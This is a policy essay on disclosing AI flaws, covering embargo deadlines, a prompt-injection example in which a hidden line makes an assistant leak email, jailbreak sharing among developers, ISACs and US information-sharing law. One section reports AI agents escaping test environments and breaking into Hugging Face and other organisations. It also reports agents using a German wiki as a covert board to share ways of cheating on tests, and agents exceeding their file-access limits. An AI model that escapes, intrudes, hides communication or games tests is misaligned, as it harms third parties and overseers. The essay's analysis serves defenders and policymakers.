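Legal protection lets a researcher report a flaw without being sued, but it doesn't settle when to make the flaw public. The usual argument for an embargo is that it gives the vendor time to fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. This works only if the vendor uses that time and no attacker finds the flaw in the meantime.

A fixed deadline for publishing a flaw gives slow vendors a reason to act. Without one, a company can ignore a report without consequence while its customers keep trusting a product that the finder knows is unsafe. A vendor also has less reason to see a deadline as a threat if it is the same for everyone. CISA and CERT/CC both use 45 days, and the researchers who got ChatGPT to repeat its training data waited 90 days before publishing. Any single deadline will be too short for some flaws and too long for others.

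A longer embargo also gives attackers more time to find the flaw themselves. Suppose the chance that some attacker finds it on any given day is q. The chance that one finds it within T days is then 1 − (1 − q)^T. If q is 0.1%, the chance is about 9% over a 90-day embargo. If q is 1%, it is about 60%, or 36% over a 45-day embargo. Even a 60% chance is better than telling every attacker on the first day, so frequent rediscovery alone doesn't defeat the case for secrecy. The case is much weaker if secrecy also slows the fix.

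### Three kinds of AI flaw

Suppose the assistant that reads the supplier's proposal runs only on its developer's servers, and the developer can change the model overnight. If the finder publishes the hidden line on day 0, attackers can use it against every user until the developer changes the model. Publication helps only the users who see the news in time to stop opening strangers' files. Waiting a few days for a fix and a retest is clearly better.

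Once the fix works, customers have nothing to install, so there is little reason to wait until day 90. The extra time mostly protects the developer's reputation. But if the developer has only blocked the exact wording of the attack, publishing that wording gives attackers a starting point for a new version. The finder can leave it out and still describe the attack and its effects. If nobody ever publishes the flaw, users whose email leaked before the fix won't know to check, and other developers won't learn to look for the same weakness.

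Suppose a transferable flaw affects six developers' systems, and only three developers have fixed it by day 90. Publishing then puts the other three companies' customers at risk, although those customers can switch products or turn off a feature. Publishing on day 0 would have put all six companies' customers at risk. If the finder never publishes, the three slow companies gain, because nobody presses them to act and their customers don't know they have a reason to leave.

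In open-source software, the first fix often reveals the flaw, since anyone can compare the old code with the new. Outsiders can't inspect a change to a hosted model this way, so one developer can fix the flaw without exposing the others. This makes a shared embargo easier to keep, but it also lets a slow developer go unnoticed more easily. A deadline is therefore very useful, provided that every developer gets a fair amount of time. In CERT/CC's 2025 jailbreak case, five companies had 50 days and X had 17. When the deadline arrives, it is probably best to publish the type of flaw and each developer's response, but withhold the working prompts for a short second period.

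Nobody can recall old copies of published weights. Once the developer has released a corrected version and warned the sites that host the model, waiting until day 90 to make the flaw public is no better than doing so on day 30.

With the hidden line, the victim is the person running the model, who can restrict what the assistant does only if they know about the flaw. Never disclosing it therefore mainly helps attackers who find it independently. With a jailbreak, the person running the model may be the attacker, who has no reason to install a safer version. Publishing the jailbreak helps such attackers a little whenever it happens, but never publishing it leaves everyone else less prepared for what they might do.

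The security firm Frontier Security recently reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got out of a British government test environment, though it did not try to break into other companies' websites, according to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. The firm's chief executive said the model's lack of guardrails made it "a very good hacking model". That information is useful to both attackers and defenders, but Moonshot had already released the weights, so attackers could have tested the model themselves.

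### Can others easily find what a language model found?

In spring 2026, open-source maintainers debated whether to keep embargoing flaws that people use language models to find in ordinary software. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a thread on a public security mailing list, the maintainer Jeremy Stanley was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could trivially find any such flaw, and to stop working on these reports in secret. Stanley cited the growing number of reports and the risk that someone would publish early. Alan Coopersmith replied that other maintainers facing similar increases in reports seemed to agree, and linked to material from the Linux kernel and three DNS server projects.

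Jacob Bachmeyer explained how an embargo can do more harm than good when others can find the same flaw with the same tool. If another well-meaning researcher finds it, the maintainers get a duplicate report. If an attacker finds it, attacks begin while the maintainers are still keeping the flaw secret. Keeping it secret also takes work, which can delay the patch.

The replies in favour of secrecy came from ROI AI, a vendor posting from its sales address. Bachmeyer suspected that a bot promoting a product wrote them, but they still deserve an answer. ROI AI argued that private reports let volunteers fix problems on their own schedule, while public ones put them under pressure and help attackers. It also doubted that duplicates were common, because it had sent about a dozen reports to one large project and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. Bachmeyer replied that many projects now discard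 AI-generated reports without answering, so the lack of complaints was weak evidence that duplicates were rare.

ROI AI made a better argument about how much detail to publish. It said one of its most effective methods was to look for engineers who describe vulnerabilities in public, because their descriptions show how to attack the software. It accepted that maintainers could work on a fix in public if they left out the sensitive details. This is a reasonable compromise, although the fix itself may still reveal the flaw.

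The two sides came closest to agreeing on what to do when duplicate reports arrive. ROI AI would use them to decide which flaws to fix first, and Bachmeyer thought they might also be a reason to drop the embargo. Duplicates are a better test of whether a flaw is still secret than Stanley's assumption, because flaws "found with a language model" differ widely in how easily others can find them. A flaw that a cheap public model finds in minutes is almost public already, while one that only an unreleased model can find may stay secret until similar models come out. However, OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to match its most capable hacking agents soon.

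OpenAI keeps the flaws it finds in other people's software private by default. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* allows publication only if the vendor agrees, if attackers are already using the flaw, or if publication is necessary to protect OpenAI, its customers or the public interest. A passed deadline is not a reason to publish under the policy. Maintainers who share Stanley's view can agree to publication.

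Stanley's argument is weaker for flaws in AI models. Volunteers can help repair open-source code once they know about a bug, but only the developer can retrain a closed model, so publicity speeds up the repair only by embarrassing the company. If others could easily rediscover such a flaw, that is a good reason to shorten the embargo, but not to drop it.

### When developers' own agents cause the incident

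The case for secrecy is even weaker when a company's AI system has broken into someone else's system. The people affected need to know, and attackers learn little from hearing only that the break-in happened.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. CNA reported in November that OpenAI and other developers had since disclosed more such escapes, often weeks or months after they occurred and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

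The table's dates for OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and other services come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its first public statement (OpenAI, 2026). The dates for Anthropic come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Meta's statement appears in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026). The last row, about a German programming wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board, draws on *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

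| Case | Event (2026) | Discovery by the company | Notice to those affected | Publication by the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | From about 10 July | Alert on 19 July, linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | By 21 July; Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion | 21 July; full report on 26 August |
| OpenAI: four accounts on other services | July | During the review, by 28 July | Still under way on 28 July | 28 July |
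| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July; one of the three not yet reached by 30 July | 30 July |
| Meta: one company | No date given | Meta's testing firm told it; no date given | No date given | 5 August, after a press report |
| OpenAI: German wiki | About two months, including part of June | OpenAI did not say | OpenAI reported it to the EU; no date given | 5 September, a day after the outside researchers' report |

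Anthropic published six days after it found the break-ins, but the first had happened about three months earlier. It began its review only after OpenAI's announcement and searched 141,006 test runs to find the six that had affected real organisations. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything. A publication deadline counted from discovery would have made almost no difference, but monitoring the tests as they ran might have helped.

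OpenAI disclosed the incident soon after the alert of 19 July, but one of its internal teams had seen agents using a shared message board and forbidden internet access in late May, about eight weeks before publication. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signs should have led to a faster response. A rule whose deadline runs from when a company "becomes aware" of an incident would have to specify whose awareness counts.

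Hugging Face published an account of the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Reuters later reported that OpenAI realised its agent was involved only after this. OpenAI said the Reuters account contained inaccuracies but didn't answer when asked what they were, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s broader review found more AI agent escape incidents*. OpenAI's own timeline supports Reuters on the order of events, because it dates the discovery of the agent's link to the intrusion to 20 July.

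The wiki case is harder to defend. Independent researchers called the Nightingale Collective found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, which had used the site to share ways of cheating on OpenAI's tests. The site's moderators were deleting pages in June. The researchers said the activity stopped abruptly after people connected to OpenAI visited the site. OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them but didn't say when it had learned of the activity.

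Some of the longest delays between an incident and its disclosure are in six reports that OpenAI published on 16 September. One describes a model that uploaded a file to the internet in October 2025 so that it could cite the file as a source. Another describes agents that shared files on a public website in April 2026, although their instructions limited them to local files. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* shows that these accounts appeared about eleven months after the first incident and about five months after the second. Neither incident was as serious as the Hugging Face break-in.

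The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disclosed its own failure faster. Agents it was testing targeted real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison. The institute gave a public account on 4 August, quoted by Cyber Daily, a week after the targeting ended. It had no models to sell, though it did have a reputation to protect because it ran the test.

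### Reasons for the delays

Companies often say that they need to finish investigating, which is a good reason to delay the full report but not the first notice. Meta promised a full account "once we have all the facts", and OpenAI published its technical report 36 days after its first statement. OpenAI's statement of 21 July described its findings as preliminary, and the company added to them on 28 and 29 July. Early statements can mislead, but telling people sooner is worth having to make a minor correction later. For example, OpenAI's first statement mentioned a "pre-release model", and the company explained a week later that it had never planned to release that model.

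Anthropic gave a different reason for withholding most of its transcripts. It said it wanted to protect the three organisations its models had broken into. OpenAI also delayed publishing details of the software vulnerabilities its agents had used, and reported one to the software's maker so that it could be patched. The usual argument for an embargo applies to such details, but it doesn't justify hiding the incident itself. Anthropic was able to publish its account without naming the organisations.

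OpenAI explained its handling of the wiki episode by saying that it resembled misalignment (behaviour the developer did not intend) that the company had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting it. It later described its earlier disclosures as ad hoc. "We've often waited until we could collate several instances into one report," the company wrote, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Sometimes it had saved them for the documents it publishes with new models. That may be a sensible way to publish research, but it doesn't help a moderator trying to find out who is filling a website with strange messages.

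Companies may also fear lawsuits and bad publicity, though none gave this as a reason. California's attorney general is reportedly investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and 15 states have demanded that evidence be kept, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Representative Pat Ryan said that after the break-in he and a colleague asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that it refused to answer their questions.

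### OpenAI's disclosure deadlines

OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with its six reports. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment staff then decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify other organisations, have no fixed deadline.

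OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The incidents that matter most to outsiders may therefore be the ones without a deadline. OpenAI could fix this by publishing a short notice within six business days in every case and adding the details later. Forlini (2026) points out in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the framework is also voluntary, so the company can still keep a case to itself.

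The next serious case became public quickly. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported on 26 September that agents had escaped again the previous weekend. By then reporters, regulators and members of Congress were watching the company, so the quick disclosure is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do under less scrutiny.

A prompt disclosure can also be incomplete. OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits, to examine the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI set the terms. Their review covered roughly one week and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued afterwards. David Krueger, who researches AI at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the company for future access and have to consider how hard they can press it. *Incident Analysis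 for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. Investigators could then check the details even if the public notice is brief.

An EU code already gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it, and fifteen days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These reports go to regulators, not the public. According to The Next Web, a dormant wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit any of the code's categories. When the wiki case became public, no US law required OpenAI to disclose it, though several bills in Congress would set reporting deadlines for developers.

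## What do information-sharing centres do, and does AI have one?

A company with no legal duty to publish an incident can still warn other organisations in private. In ordinary cybersecurity, companies often do this through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a member body where organisations in the same industry share information about threats. The banking, hospital and telecommunications industries each have one. AI probably doesn't yet, although the White House called for an AI-ISAC in July 2025. Six large developers share information about flaws with each other under a private agreement. The law that protects companies when they share threat information expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again.

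### How a warning passes through a sector centre

Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) go back to May 1998, when President Clinton signed a directive on protecting critical infrastructure, such as power, water and banking systems. Private companies owned most of these systems, so the government often couldn't see attacks on them. The directive encouraged the owners to set up a centre for exchanging warnings, and different sectors then built their own. Financial firms opened the first in 1999.

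Members usually pay for an ISAC through annual fees, which tend to be higher for larger organisations, and they often run it too. AT&T and seven other telecommunications companies founded a new non-profit centre in 2026, with their heads of security as its first board, according to ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group*. They chose a former CISA and FBI official to manage it day to day. A company that watches only its own network will miss some threats, and the founders hoped to catch more of them by sharing what they see.

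Suppose someone sends a bank's purchasing department a file containing the hidden line from the supplier's proposal, and the line makes the bank's AI assistant forward an email to a stranger. The bank's security team finds the line and sends its ISAC the hidden text, the sender's address and a description of what the assistant did. The ISAC's analysts remove the bank's name and anything else that would identify it, such as staff names. They can then compare the attack with other members' reports and write a warning.

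The warning also needs a label showing how far members may share it, and most centres use the colours of the Traffic Light Protocol. Red restricts a warning to the people who receive it directly. Amber lets them share it inside their organisation and with clients who need it, green lets them share it with others in their field, and clear lets anyone publish it. The bank might ask for amber until the assistant's developer has fixed the flaw, and green after that. Members receive the warning by email, on a private website or as a data feed that their security tools can read, so another bank could search its inboxes for the same sender within minutes.

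This helps other banks defend themselves, but it doesn't fix the assistant. An ISAC mainly warns organisations that may be attacked, while a coordinator such as CERT/CC works with the companies that have to fix the product. The bank should also report the flaw to the developer or to CERT/CC. The colour marks have no legal force of their own, so a centre relies on its membership agreement, and on members not wanting to lose access to everyone else's warnings, to get them respected.

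Warnings can also stay within a sector. In May 2000 a sharing organisation for financial firms learned of the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the government did, but didn't directly alert the agencies concerned. The virus went on to reach an estimated 10% of internet-connected devices and caused billions of dollars in damage. CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), an article from a Washington think tank, uses the case as an example of what happened when companies had legal reasons not to share. It is weak evidence for that, because an organisation with no routine for calling the government would have behaved the same way. It is better evidence that a centre can work for its members and still leave everyone else uninformed.

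Fees can't always support a centre. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, runs the Multi-State ISAC for state and local governments. For years CISA paid much of the cost, and towns could join for free. CISA cut part of the money in March 2025 and ended its funding agreement on 30 September, and the centre began charging for membership.

Without federal money, the model will probably work for some members and not others. A state or a large city can afford the fee, but a small town with one IT worker may drop out, even though it needs other people's warnings more than most because it is badly placed to spot an attack by itself. The remaining members would then no longer hear about attacks that begin with easy targets. An AI-ISAC funded by fees would have a similar problem, because the big developers could easily pay but a rural hospital that uses their models might not join.

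### The plan for an AI-ISAC

President Trump's AI Action Plan gave the job of setting up the AI-ISAC to the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA. The department was to work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and with the National Cyber Director's staff at the White House. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the stated purpose is to promote the sharing of "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure sectors. That wording covers attacks on AI systems and on the organisations that run infrastructure, but it doesn't obviously cover flaws that involve no attacker, such as bias or bad medical advice. Someone who finds a biased hiring model would probably have to report it elsewhere.

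On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior cybersecurity official at CISA, told reporters that a draft memo on the centre was going through the agencies and that he knew of no timeline. Officials had a couple of options and were still working out how to balance government and industry leadership, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Andersen didn't want to copy what companies already had, and he wanted to get the design right the first time so that the industry wouldn't feel the need to build "a separate, parallel group".

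The AI-ISAC probably hadn't opened by early December, since later accounts of federal work on AI security don't mention it. The existing channels that Meserole described to a House subcommittee in June (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026) did not include an AI-ISAC. He advised policymakers to improve those channels, arguing that building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting new institutions. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that runs one of the channels, so he has some interest in this recommendation. CNA reported that in November the president's AI task force was still discussing national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. By then the Treasury had launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and patching vulnerabilities, which may have made the AI-ISAC seem less urgent.

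### Why have a centre for a technology?

The AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. The main argument for it is that a flaw in a model can affect every sector that uses the model. If six banks, three hospitals and a water utility use assistants built on the same model, the hidden line may work against all ten. Today the bank's warning goes to other banks. The hospitals hear about it only if someone passes it from the financial centre to the health centre, or if one of them suffers the same attack. A centre for AI could send one warning to everyone who uses the model and to the developer, who can change it.

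But members of a sector centre have more in common than members of an AI-ISAC would. Banks run similar systems, answer to many of the same regulators and have exchanged warnings for decades. In an AI-ISAC, a developer would want to know how attackers got past its safeguards, while a water utility would want to know which setting to change that day. Developers would also share the centre with their customers, and a company may hesitate to tell customers about a flaw it can't fix yet.

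It therefore matters a great deal whether the members are mostly developers or users. The Action Plan's wording suggests a centre for users across many sectors. Cybersecurity Dive expected something closer to a developers' group, in which AI companies would share information with each other and the government, and federal agencies would then alert businesses. A developers' group would be easier to start because it needs few members. However, every hospital would then depend on a federal agency for warnings, and CISA was trying to replace lost staff when Andersen spoke.

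A reasonable compromise would be for the AI-ISAC to supply the sector centres with information. Its staff could work out which products a flaw affects and what the developer is doing about it, and the health or financial centre could turn this into advice for its members. Small organisations then wouldn't need to pay for a second membership or read the same warning twice.

Some of the most useful information developers have is about attackers more than flaws. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its model into carrying out 80 to 90% of an espionage campaign under human supervision. Anthropic detected the campaign through its own monitoring. A target might notice a break-in but would struggle to tell that an AI model was behind it, or that the same group was attacking others. The attack depended on a flaw, since the model did work it should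 have refused, and developers of other models would want to know how the group got it to do so. A bank would mostly want the group's methods and internet addresses, which sector centres already know how to circulate.

### What agencies and developers already share

CISA had published instructions for this kind of sharing in January 2025, six months before the Action Plan. Its *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* is for partners of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which the agency plans cyber defence with companies and foreign governments. According to CISA, the playbook explains how partners can share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, what protections apply, and what the agency does with the information. Using it is voluntary, and it can't give companies any protection that the law doesn't already provide.

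The nearest thing to a working AI-ISAC is the Frontier Model Forum's agreement among its members, which are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies signed it in March 2025, after about a year of work by their experts and lawyers, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Before that, the Forum had already helped to notify researchers at other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaking vulnerabilities. The agreement covers three kinds of information about the most capable models:

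- weaknesses that someone could exploit, such as jailbreaks and ways of poisoning training data
- threats, such as groups that try to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, and the methods they use
- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control

The agreement gives members more reason to warn a rival, because they receive warnings in return and the rival can use the information only in certain ways. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. For example, a member can test its own model for the reported flaw, improve its safeguards or create training examples that close a known gap.

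Members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures with one another, according to its February 2026 *Progress Update*. Developers therefore do tell competitors about some flaws, though outside researchers have seen little sign of it. The Forum also used the shared material to build tests for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve both good and harmful purposes.

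It is hard to judge how well the arrangement works. The Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but neither of its two 2026 accounts includes figures for how many flaws members shared, how long the warnings took or how many recipients then fixed their own models. The accounts also don't cover whether a member passes on a jailbreak that an outside researcher has reported. A finder who tells one member has in effect told six if members do this routinely, but otherwise still needs CERT/CC or a dozen separate reports.

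Six companies are also a small group. CERT/CC's 2025 jailbreak case also involved DeepSeek and X, which don't belong to the Forum. The hospitals and banks that use the models aren't members either. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers first and is exploring how to share with governments. Adding Chinese developers may be difficult, since Meserole has asked for guidance on what companies can share under export control law as well as antitrust law.

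The Forum wants to keep this kind of exchange separate from incident reporting, which requires a company to notify an authority after a defined event. It argues that companies will share less if taking part could trigger a legal duty to report. The concern is fair for early signs and near misses, which a company may not understand when it first mentions them. But the Forum's members would have to file these reports, so they have an interest in keeping the duties narrow. Lawmakers could address most of the concern by basing the duty on how serious the event is. A company would then have to report a break-in whether or not it had told other developers, but discussing a harmless oddity with them wouldn't create a duty to report it.

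### What does the 2015 information-sharing law protect?

Companies that discuss their weaknesses take legal risks. A customer who is later harmed could use the discussion as evidence that the company knew about a flaw, a regulator could treat it as an admission, and a meeting between competitors can raise antitrust questions. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes many of these risks for organisations that voluntarily share information about cyber threats. Lawyers often call the act CISA 2015, but it is separate from the agency CISA.

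Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) summarises the law's main protections. Private organisations can exchange covered information without antitrust liability. They can also monitor their own systems for attacks, which might otherwise break wiretapping rules. Shared information is exempt from public-records requests, and sharing it doesn't forfeit trade-secret protection or legal privilege. The law also limits what federal agencies may do with shared information, and CNAS explains that regulators can't use it in proceedings against the company. Protection from lawsuits is strongest when a company shares through DHS-designated channels. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat.

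The law also overrides conflicting state laws. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) calls this critical because a company could otherwise comply with federal law and still be sued under another rule.

All of this depends on whether the information counts as a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure". An indicator is roughly any information needed to describe or identify a threat to a computer system, including a security vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control. A security control protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. A defensive measure detects, prevents or reduces such a threat. Congress wrote these definitions before chatbots were common and left them unchanged when it renewed the law in February 2026, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act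 of 2015 through September 2026*.

### Does a jailbreak count as a cyber threat?

The definitions fit the hidden line well if it makes the assistant leak the worker's email, because the attack breaches confidentiality and the statute expressly includes methods of getting a legitimate user to help an attacker unknowingly. The fit is less certain if the line only makes the summary misleading, though a lawyer could argue that this damages the integrity of the information the assistant processes.

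A jailbreak that makes a model explain how to build a weapon fits the statute much less well. The user stays in their own account, nobody's data leaks and the service keeps running. The model's refusal is a safeguard, but it protects the public more than the computer. The statute also excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service, and many jailbreaks violate those terms without breaking any law.

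A developer could counter that its safety filter is a technical control, that the jailbreak defeats it, and that the forbidden answer is information the filter was protecting. This argument is stronger if the jailbreak reveals confidential data, and stronger still if attackers use it to make the model break into other computers, because the jailbreak is then one step in an ordinary cyberattack. To be safe, a developer might share the jailbreak together with evidence of such an attack, but it can't do that if nobody has exploited the weakness.

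The law mostly doesn't cover unsafe behaviour that involves no attacker. A biased hiring model and a chatbot that invents legal precedents don't threaten anyone's computer. An agent that breaks into another company's system does, so details of how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face would probably be covered, even though no human attacker had sent them there. A report that the same agents had cheated on a test probably wouldn't be covered if they had done it without breaking into anything.

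Companies have little official help with these questions. CNAS points out that the DHS guidance from November 2025 doesn't mention AI, and argues that the uncertainty discourages sharing. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, says that several experts it consulted named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for people who use AI in cyber defence. According to Bureaucracy Times' account of the same report, in *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), uncertainty about liability was a major reason companies were reluctant to share.

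At the June hearing, Meserole said the Forum had taken a "fairly conservative approach" because of antitrust law even to discussing how to identify distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. The members hadn't discussed how to counter it, according to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). A rival can collect those answers through ordinary accounts without breaking into anything, so the 2015 law may not cover warnings about distillation. CNAS suggests that Congress add signs of distillation, such as unusual patterns of queries, to the information that companies can safely share.

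The same companies have exchanged jailbreaks under their private agreement, so unclear protection doesn't stop all sharing. It is probably a bigger obstacle for a company that lacks the Forum's legal preparation, or for one that wants to share with hospitals and utilities as well as other developers.

Section 1706 of the House version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA would add a definition of AI to the law, update the government's procedures and guidance, and address the use of AI strictly for cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. This might prompt DHS to explain how the law applies to models, but defining AI doesn't by itself make a jailbreak a cyber threat indicator. Congress could settle whether jailbreaks count by naming methods of defeating a model's safeguards in the definition of an indicator. It would then have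 to decide whether to include safeguards against weapons advice or only those that protect computers.

### Two lapses and another deadline

The law originally ran for ten years. Since then Congress has renewed it for a few months at a time, always in government funding bills, and has twice let it lapse. Bureaucracy Times gives the dates of the lapses, and Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes the latest extension.

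| Period | Status of the 2015 law |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force for its original term |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force after a first extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed again |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force after a second extension |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force after a third extension |

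According to Wiley Rein, the February 2026 renewal applied retroactively to the original expiry date, so companies that had shared information during the gaps were probably protected. They couldn't have counted on that at the time, and a cautious lawyer would have told them to wait.

Most of the politicians and industry groups involved want a longer renewal. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He wants any long-term renewal to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, and CNAS reports that he has also tried to remove the law's liability protections. Senators Gary Peters and Mike Rounds have proposed a ten-year extension without other changes. Section 1706 would extend the law through 2035, and 35 business associations asked the negotiators on 1 November to keep it in the final NDAA.

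The Senate failed to open debate on its version of the NDAA on 14 July, mainly because Democrats objected to military action against Iran and to the bill's overall cost. The House passed its version on 22 July. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a package that would fund the government after 11 December and might include the NDAA (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Negotiations were continuing, and Thune hoped to have a text that weekend. Congress could renew the 2015 law in either the funding part of the package or the NDAA. A short extension in the funding part would avoid another lapse but leave the questions about AI unanswered.

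The harm from a lapse is uncertain. CNAS quotes a legislative staffer who predicted that the flow of threat information would fall by perhaps 80 to 90 percent. But Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance and co-wrote the CNAS article, said in October 2026 that he had not seen much change in sharing despite the lack of a long-term extension. Many organisations have contracts that let them keep sharing, and some may have assumed that Congress would soon restore the law.

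Short extensions of the 2015 law are probably a bigger problem for new arrangements than for old ones. Banks have shared warnings since 1999 and can rely on existing habits and contracts. The founders of an AI-ISAC would have to persuade competing developers to commit for years when their legal protection might end in a week. In July, industry associations told House leaders that the Gold Eagle programme would be at risk without the law.

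### CIPAC and ANCHOR-CI

The 2015 law protects specific pieces of information, such as a malicious address or a description of a vulnerability. Companies and officials also need to discuss an industry's weaknesses at length and decide how to address them. Federal law normally requires committees that advise the government to meet in public and release their records, which could expose those weaknesses to attackers. In 2006 DHS therefore created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which was exempt from those rules.

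DHS closed CIPAC in March 2025 as part of a general removal of advisory councils. Threat Beat's *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026) reports that oil and gas leaders then refused to give the government a cybersecurity working group's findings and cancelled a spring meeting, because they no longer knew what they could safely share. This is better evidence of harm than the forecasts about the 2015 law, because the government did fail to get information. It is still one example, from a publication arguing for CIPAC's protections to return.

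About 15 months after closing CIPAC, DHS set up a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the DHS filing leaves out CIPAC's liability protections. Industry representatives complain about the omission because they valued those protections more than any other feature of CIPAC. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, wants the government to deal with the legal risks that keep companies from discussing sensitive incidents.

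Accounts differ on what protection CIPAC gave. Health-ISAC describes protection from liability, which let executives talk without fear of antitrust or regulatory trouble, while Threat Beat attributes that openness to an exemption from open-meeting and public-records rules. The two protections differ because a private meeting can still lead to a lawsuit if someone later learns what happened in it. Companies may therefore have felt safer under CIPAC than they legally were. That feeling was still useful if it got them to talk, and DHS will have trouble restoring it with a charter that doesn't mention protection.

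ANCHOR-CI may be better suited than CIPAC was to bringing people together on AI security. Andersen said in February that CIPAC had no explicit focus on cybersecurity and no clear place for some infrastructure operators. He expected the new framework to let CISA convene groups on a single topic, such as industrial control systems or undersea cables. A working group on AI models could bring developers together with hospitals and utilities, perhaps sooner than DHS could open an AI-ISAC.

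Developers would still want to know whether a customer could sue over what they shared through an information-sharing centre. The 2015 law would cover some of the technical details while it remained in force, but a frank account of a jailbreak that the developer can't fix might have no protection. At its November meeting, the president's AI task force discussed how infrastructure operators could report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. CNA's report mentions options but no decision.

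## What does the federal Gold Eagle clearinghouse handle?

Gold Eagle handles flaws that AI tools find in ordinary software. Its public instructions don't invite reports of flaws in AI models, such as one that makes a chatbot leak email, although its official description as an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" could suggest otherwise. Someone who finds a flaw in an AI model should probably report it elsewhere.

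### What the executive order requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form the clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the Secretary of Homeland Security (through the director of CISA) and, through the director of the National Security Agency, the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defence secretary. The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline.

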